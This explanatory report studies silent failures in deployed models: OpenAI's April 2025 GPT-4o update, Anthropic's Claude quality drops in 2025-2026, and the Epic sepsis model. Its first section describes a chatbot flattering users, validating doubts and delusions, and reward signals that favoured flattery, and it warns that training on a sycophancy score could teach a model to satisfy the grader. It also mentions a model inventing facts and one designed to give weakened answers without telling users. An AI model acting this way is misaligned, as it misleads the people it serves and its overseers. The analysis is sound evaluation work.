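On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The failure was silent, because flattery produces no error message, but OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) then gave an unusually detailed account of the checks that had failed to stop the update.

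### Four checks before launch

Each candidate version of the model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced staff who spent a long time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
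| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

An A/B test compares the behaviour of users given a new version with that of users who still have the old one. The safety result in the table comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

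None of the four checks included a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

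In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, software rates the answers with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user presents a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, because some people dislike criticism. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.65. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody intended it. The same thing happens if the thumbs signal stays at a quarter and a second new signal with the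 same bias makes up another quarter, even though each change would look harmless when engineers tested it alone.

This is close to OpenAI's early explanation. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and user feedback, that had each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

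According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a 2023 Anthropic study found that models trained to predict human preferences often chose well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. But preference training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three small open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

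That result concerns how sycophantic a model is in general, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sudden jump between two versions. The open models also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, not from clicks in a live product. So the study doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in April, but it suggests that a good deal of sycophancy would remain without that signal.

The A/B test could not detect the flattery because it relied on the same kind of user approval as the new reward. A model that learns to flatter because users click thumbs-up on flattery will also get more thumbs-ups in the test. A more useful model would too, so the total does not distinguish between them. Adding users to the test would only measure approval more precisely. Counting how many users return each day has a similar weakness, since people may come back for praise as well as for help.

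In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed its focus on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but be tired of them after a week. To avoid the shared bias, an evaluation has to measure something other than approval, such as how often the model praises a plan that independent reviewers consider bad.

### From rollout to rollback

Some testers were uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. After two days of watching feedback and internal data, the company accepted on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the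 model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The detection delay was therefore three days. But if onset means the day the model reached the public, the first signal came before onset, because testers were uneasy before the rollout.

These dates cover only the April update, and ChatGPT was still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which had improved in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version. If the failure is sycophancy in general, it began in March or earlier, and OpenAI did not substantially correct it until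 August, when GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default. Some users suffered psychological harm in the meantime.

### When an impression should stop a launch

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. OpenAI agrees that launching was the wrong call. Both judgments are based on a case in which the testers turned out to be right. Lambert points out that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to pin down why. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, and without that figure nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of their unease.

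Suppose that testers are uneasy about eight of 20 updates, and that two of the eight are actually bad. The testers' unease then has a positive predictive value of 25%, and a rule that blocked every update they were uneasy about would stop six good ones. Suppose also that one of the eight wins its A/B test. If flattering models win such tests 90% of the time and good updates win 60% of the time, the chance that this update is bad rises from 25% to 33%. A good A/B result should therefore slightly increase testers' concern if they are worried about flattery, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to discount their concern.

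If there is a 33% chance that the update is bad, delaying it is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than twice as much harm as a needless delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a bad launch would easily do more than twice the harm of a needless week's delay. Cancelling the update would be harder to justify, because its improvements would be lost too. A vague impression is therefore enough reason for a short delay, which the company should use to turn the impression into something it can test.

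One way to check whether a new version is more flattering than the old one is a blind comparison. Ten testers who have not discussed the matter each read answers from both versions, without knowing which is which, and pick the more flattering set. If the versions were equally flattering, nine or more testers would pick the new one only about 1% of the time. After users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, ran a similar but larger double-blind comparison, using 850 conversations and 490 paid evaluators.

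It is unclear how vague the testers' impressions were in April. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault by name, and OpenAI had a written rule against it but no metric that covered it. That would be a much stronger reason to hold the release than a feeling that something was off.

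### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- let some volunteers try certain updates early
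- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI published the sycophancy evaluation in August 2025, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers showed 69% less sycophancy from the fast version than from GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. This was a better use of A/B testing than in April, because OpenAI examined the answers instead of asking whether people liked them. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's rate of sycophancy in these tests, so the fast version's rate is unknown.

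OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. That may repeat the earlier mistake in a new form, since a model can learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more candid. OpenAI does not say whether the training score and the evaluation use the same grader. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large short-term improvement, but warns that this kind of training could eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

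### What sycophancy tests measure

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, which they test in different ways. SycEval measures how often a model gives up correct answers to medical and mathematical questions when met with increasingly forceful counterarguments. In an older set of tests by Perez and colleagues, a user states their views and then asks the model to choose between two positions. ELEPHANT counts how often a model's personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

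Yang and colleagues ran the first three on their open models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after the initial training on raw text and after all later training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (gives up a correct answer) | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Perez (agrees with a stated opinion) | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
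| ELEPHANT (protects the user's self-image) | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

The same training made all three models firmer about facts and more agreeable about opinions and personal matters, so a company that ran only SycEval would have reported progress. Syco-bench, which includes tests for siding with the user in an argument and playing along with delusions, also found only weak relationships between the results of its four small tests. Of the tests in the table, ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring the main problem of April 2025, which was ChatGPT's validation of users.

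Most of these scores also use another language model as a judge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, reports a concern that researchers typically use such judges without checking them against what people perceive as sycophantic. Some validation is normal, so human answers to the same questions are a useful baseline, and AI systems do poorly against it. In one example from a 2026 study in *Science*, reproduced by The Decoder, a user described having feelings for a junior colleague. A human called the behaviour toxic and predatory, while Anthropic's model Claude praised the user's "honorable path".

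Sycophancy in real conversations varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of chats in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In June 2026, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. A test that only penalises agreement would miss that error. The companies define sycophancy differently and measure it in different conversations, so their figures cannot be used to rank Claude against ChatGPT.

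OpenAI faced conflicting signals again in August 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, but it reports tests of emotional reliance and self-harm in which software simulates a difficult user through a long conversation. In the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke the company's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A live experiment showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI launched the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

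This live experiment gave better evidence than the one in April 2025, because it counted bad responses instead of approval. It could still miss a rare fault. If one conversation in 10,000 normally contained a bad response and the rate tripled, a sample of 10,000 would include at most one such conversation about 20% of the time.

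## Claude's drops in answer quality in 2025 and 2026

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic update before its launch, but customers were the first to notice that Claude had become worse. They complained in August 2025 and again in March 2026, and each time Anthropic took weeks to trace the complaints to three separate causes. It described the causes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). All six were in the servers and software around the trained models, so Claude kept answering but made more mistakes.

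### Three server faults in August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4, the medium-sized Claude model, began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted.

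The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses its next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and software then draws one at random from the most probable. Because the model is spread over many chips, the software must compare probabilities across them. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers added a workaround.

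In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug now sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong ones. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

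| Fault | Introduced | Models | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Compiler bug | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

These dates come from the investigation. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the compiler bug as starting and ending one day later.

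Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It released a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, so the detection delay was at most 30 days, and told the public about the problem on 9 September. It reacted to corrupted output much faster, at least for Opus. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an announcement describing 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August, and the dates match the corruption fault. One screenshot of a Thai word in an English answer proves that something is broken, but users whose requests were misrouted just got worse answers and had no better ones to compare them with.

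### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The causes of the lower answer quality in 2026 were all in the software that connects users to the model. Anthropic confirmed immediately that its servers and programming interface (API) were working properly. Sending test questions straight to the model would therefore not have revealed the problems.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed | Days in use |
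|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much of this it does. At high effort it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its tests had detected that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find. Most users stayed on medium, but people rarely change defaults, so this was weak evidence that they were content.

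The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. Claude still had the files it had edited but not its reasons for editing them, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the servers reprocess text instead of reusing stored results, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. That side effect is easy to count and might have set off an ordinary alarm, but only sessions that had gone idle contributed to it.

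The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%. They reversed the change in four days, partly because they were already looking for faults.

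### How an average hides a fault

Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of requests successfully, but only 60% when a fault affects them. If the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the overall success rate falls by 0.8% of 20 points, from 80% to 79.84%. If it affects 16%, the rate falls to 76.8%.

To detect such a drop, engineers can compare a set of requests from before the fault with an equally large set from after it. The number they need in each set is roughly

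cases per set ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the normal success rate and d is the drop. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For the fault that affects 0.8% of traffic, d is 0.0016 and each set needs about 980,000 cases. For the one that affects 16%, d is 0.032 and each set needs about 2,450 (a more exact formula gives 2,600). The share of traffic is 20 times smaller, so the test has to be 400 times larger.

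Anthropic first deploys changes to small groups of users, but these trials have the same weakness. In a trial of 1,000 requests, a fault in 0.8% of them would affect eight and cause one or two extra failures. About 200 requests would fail anyway, and chance often changes that number by a dozen.

The remedy is to avoid averaging affected requests with unaffected ones. If the engineers could compare the two groups directly, fewer than 100 requests from each would be enough. Success rates for each type of server might therefore have exposed the misrouting within hours, if someone could judge which answers were successful. But engineers do not know in advance whether to split the data by server, model, session length or software version, and every extra split adds a chance of a false alarm, as with the lender's 50 features.

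### Why tests and staff use missed the faults

Dilution was only part of the problem in 2025. Anthropic says that its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, for example, Claude may run the code, see the error and fix it. The test then records a success, although a user would have waited longer and perhaps lost confidence in the tool. Anthropic also did not continuously test the production systems, where the misrouting occurred.

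Quality is harder to measure in live use because nobody marks the answers. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess live output beyond error rates and response times. Automatic measures used in place of accuracy can also mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked how consistent the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were over 30 conversations of 100 turns each. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after the model had lost most of its accuracy, and it rose between turns 6 and 15. As the model failed, its answers became more alike and still read well, so an alarm triggered by a drop in consistency would not have gone off at that point.

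In 2026, many staff used versions of Claude Code built for testing new features, rather than the version customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a typical automated test would not include. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff use. Once engineers were looking for it, they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

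### Privacy and the missing comparison

Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Submitted conversations are also mostly bad ones, so without a sample of ordinary conversations, engineers cannot calculate how common a fault is or whether it has become more common since last month.

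Software can count some faults without an engineer reading anything, as Anthropic's automatic classifier did for sycophancy. This works when someone has already described the fault. After the first report of stray Thai characters, a classifier for them is much easier to write than one for "Claude seems to have forgotten why it did that" would be. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

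Requiring users to let a company keep more data for inspection can also limit what outsiders can inspect. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators then withheld their proprietary test questions.

### Complaints as evidence

Users were the first to notice because they work on real tasks and see whole sessions. A developer stuck on a faulty server experiences the full drop from 80% to 60%, rather than the smaller drop in the average across all servers. But a model that is working properly also sometimes gives a run of bad answers, and Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

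Extending the example shows why early complaints looked like ordinary grumbling. Suppose each session sends 20 requests to a single server, and users complain whenever eight or more fail. This happens by chance in 3.2% of sessions on healthy servers, compared with 58% on faulty ones. Without any fault, 100,000 sessions would produce about 3,200 complaints. If 0.8% of sessions are on faulty servers, the total rises to about 3,700, and only 13% of those complaints come from faulty servers. A popular social media post could cause a similar rise. If 16% of sessions are affected, there are about 12,000 complaints, 78% of them from faulty servers.

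Anthropic found the early reports in August 2025 hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when the misrouting spread, but staff didn't immediately connect the jump with what seemed to be a routine change. The reports also contradicted one another, because several faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms.

Anthropic was also slow to believe users' complaints in 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes customers who felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by Claude, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had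 begun editing code before researching the problem, where it had previously researched first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) replied that a recent update hid Claude's reasoning from users' files without reducing it, which could have distorted Laurenzo's analysis. He also pointed to the new effort setting and explained how to raise it. His objection about hidden reasoning was fair, but it didn't explain the change in Claude's behavior. His advice on effort was also correct, but it could have misled users affected by the lost-reasoning bug, because people who know of one cause can easily stop looking for another. Laurenzo dated much of the decline in reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. Her finding may have come from the hidden reasoning, or from another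 change in February that let Claude decide how long to reason.

In another exchange, a user gave Cherny the reference numbers of five conversations so that he could read them. The effort setting was high in all of them, which ruled out a low setting as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny could compare good and bad answers from the same sessions, which a general complaint wouldn't have allowed. But the five conversations were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't establish how common the problem was. Users also disagreed about whether his suggested workaround helped. In its April account, Anthropic credited the discovery of the faults to people who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

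This source of evidence may weaken as people supervise Claude less closely. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but can go unnoticed in an automated process until three tasks later.

### Remedies and later incidents

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on production systems and better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one. These measures were aimed mainly at servers, and the next spring's faults were in Claude Code. In April 2026 the company therefore said it would:

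- have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code
- run a broad set of tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes
- release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a longer trial period
- give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code

Some evidence supports the last of these. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the lost-reasoning bug when it had enough of the code to read, while Opus 4.6 did not. A gradual release helps if engineers compare people on the new version with people on the old one. People who haven't received the change then no longer dilute the fault's measured effect, although sessions that never trigger the fault still do.

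There is no clear sign that Anthropic now catches silent failures sooner. A member of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News that a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 was gone by 28 January. The lost-reasoning bug two months later lasted 15 days. Anthropic has published no comparable investigation since April, so later detection delays are unknown. In August, Zheng (郑, 2026) reported in *Anthropic 技术栈里的「五宗罪」由何而来？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, that users again felt Claude was getting worse despite upgrades. Those complaints may have been ordinary grumbling or the first sign of another fault.

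By contrast, failures that produce error messages can be announced or fixed within minutes. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later (Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). When errors rose again on 27 November, the company announced a fix six minutes after its first notice (Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

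Some users have tried to monitor Claude from outside. One user's tracker ran 50 programming tasks a day. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error on 50 tasks is about plus or minus 11 points, too wide to reveal a 3% drop. The tracker's author acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily results were not very useful and said they cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. A co-creator of the benchmark it used recommended running 300 tasks at least five times a day, which would cost $3,000 or more a day at the same prices.

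A cheaper method is to request a single token repeatedly and record the probabilities the model gives to the possible tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for more than four months on 189 model services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Like the drift alarms, this method detects changes but not whether answers are worse. It would also miss faults in a program such as Claude Code. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, an hourly check would hit that server only about once every five days.

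Drops in quality can also be deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 was designed to give weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's documentation and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the weakened answers succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, a comparison of averages would need about 700 million cases in each set to detect the drop. Someone who had read the documentation could detect it with fewer than 100 in each by testing only the kinds of request it described.

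## The Epic sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the country's leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model processes the patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and returns a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears on a doctor's or nurse's screen if the score reaches it.

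The alerts warn staff about patients but do not show how well the model detects sepsis. A nurse who checks a flagged patient and finds nothing wrong has seen one false alarm, and even a good model for a rare illness often produces those. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert. To find out that the model performs poorly, someone has to collect thousands of its scores, establish which patients had sepsis and when it began, and compare the two. The first independent comparison appeared in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model.

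### The 2021 validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports sepsis in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of those with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% (843 / 2,552) and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 / 6,971). Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's internal documents had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021).

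The model correctly flagged 843 patients, and doctors gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of them. If an alert might have helped only those 183, staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explains Epic's definition in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The time of intervention is a proxy label for the start of the illness. Clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. Singh does not think Epic made an error in its analysis,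 but he says its definition is not the one that matters to patients.

Hospitals had used the model for about three years before these results came out. Michigan's records contained all the evidence in the study by October 2019, so the first signal came no later than that. It is harder to date when people recognized the failure, because Epic disputed the result.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also catch fewer than 33% of cases and leave the AUROC at 0.63. Michigan's threshold was also within the range Epic suggested. When a later study found that the alerts came late, Epic made the opposite objection, that the study's threshold was several points higher than most customers used, as Becker's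 Hospital Review reported. A lower threshold gives earlier alerts but more false alarms.

Epic made a stronger point when it said that the Michigan study had not tuned the model to local patients. The model's accuracy does vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. But a hospital needs the same outcome data to tune the model as to check it.

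The company also denied that its model was secret, telling TechTarget that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Hospitals could therefore see more of the formula than patients or outside researchers could, but they could not tell from it how often the model would be right about their own patients.

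The best evidence in Epic's favour came from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reports that patients whose clinicians had access to the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients with usual care. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the antibiotics came almost an hour faster. Both doctors and pharmacists received the warnings, so part of the benefit may be due to how the hospital organised its response. A model with mediocre accuracy can evidently still help if somebody acts on its alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that combined 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. Those studies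 cover alert systems in general, so they are only weak evidence about Epic's.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Version 1 of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and an alert appears at 10:20. At 10:55 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. If an evaluation counts every score before 10:55, the model appears to have given 35 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

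In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team measured the effect of changing only the period from which they took each patient's highest score.

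| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The positive predictive value in the last row, 5%, is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so a patient with an alert at that stage was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

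Part of the fall occurs because records contain less data early in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. When they counted only the earlier scores, the simple model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference suggests that Epic's model relied partly on what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that the data encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

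Two public emergency departments in Houston nevertheless switched on version 1 in December 2022, more than a year after the first Michigan results. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits there during 2023. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median lead time was zero minutes. For predicting sepsis within six hours, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. This positive predictive value is a strict measure, because 1,703 of the alerts counted as false alarms were for patients who did have sepsis, but outside the six-hour window. Over the whole visit, the positive predictive value was 31%.

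### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, before the critical validation appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs as the original did. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients.

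Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025 in four health systems that had each retrained it locally. Once version 2 was in use, it triggered the alerts while version 1 kept producing scores in the background, so the team could compare both versions on the same patients. They excluded scores produced after sepsis began. At each site they chose the threshold at which version 2 flagged 60% of patients with sepsis.

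| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per patient encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Evaluations per true case within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and threshold. Comparing the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.92 at MetroHealth would exaggerate the progress, because version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the new study. The most important improvement is in timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on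 the site.

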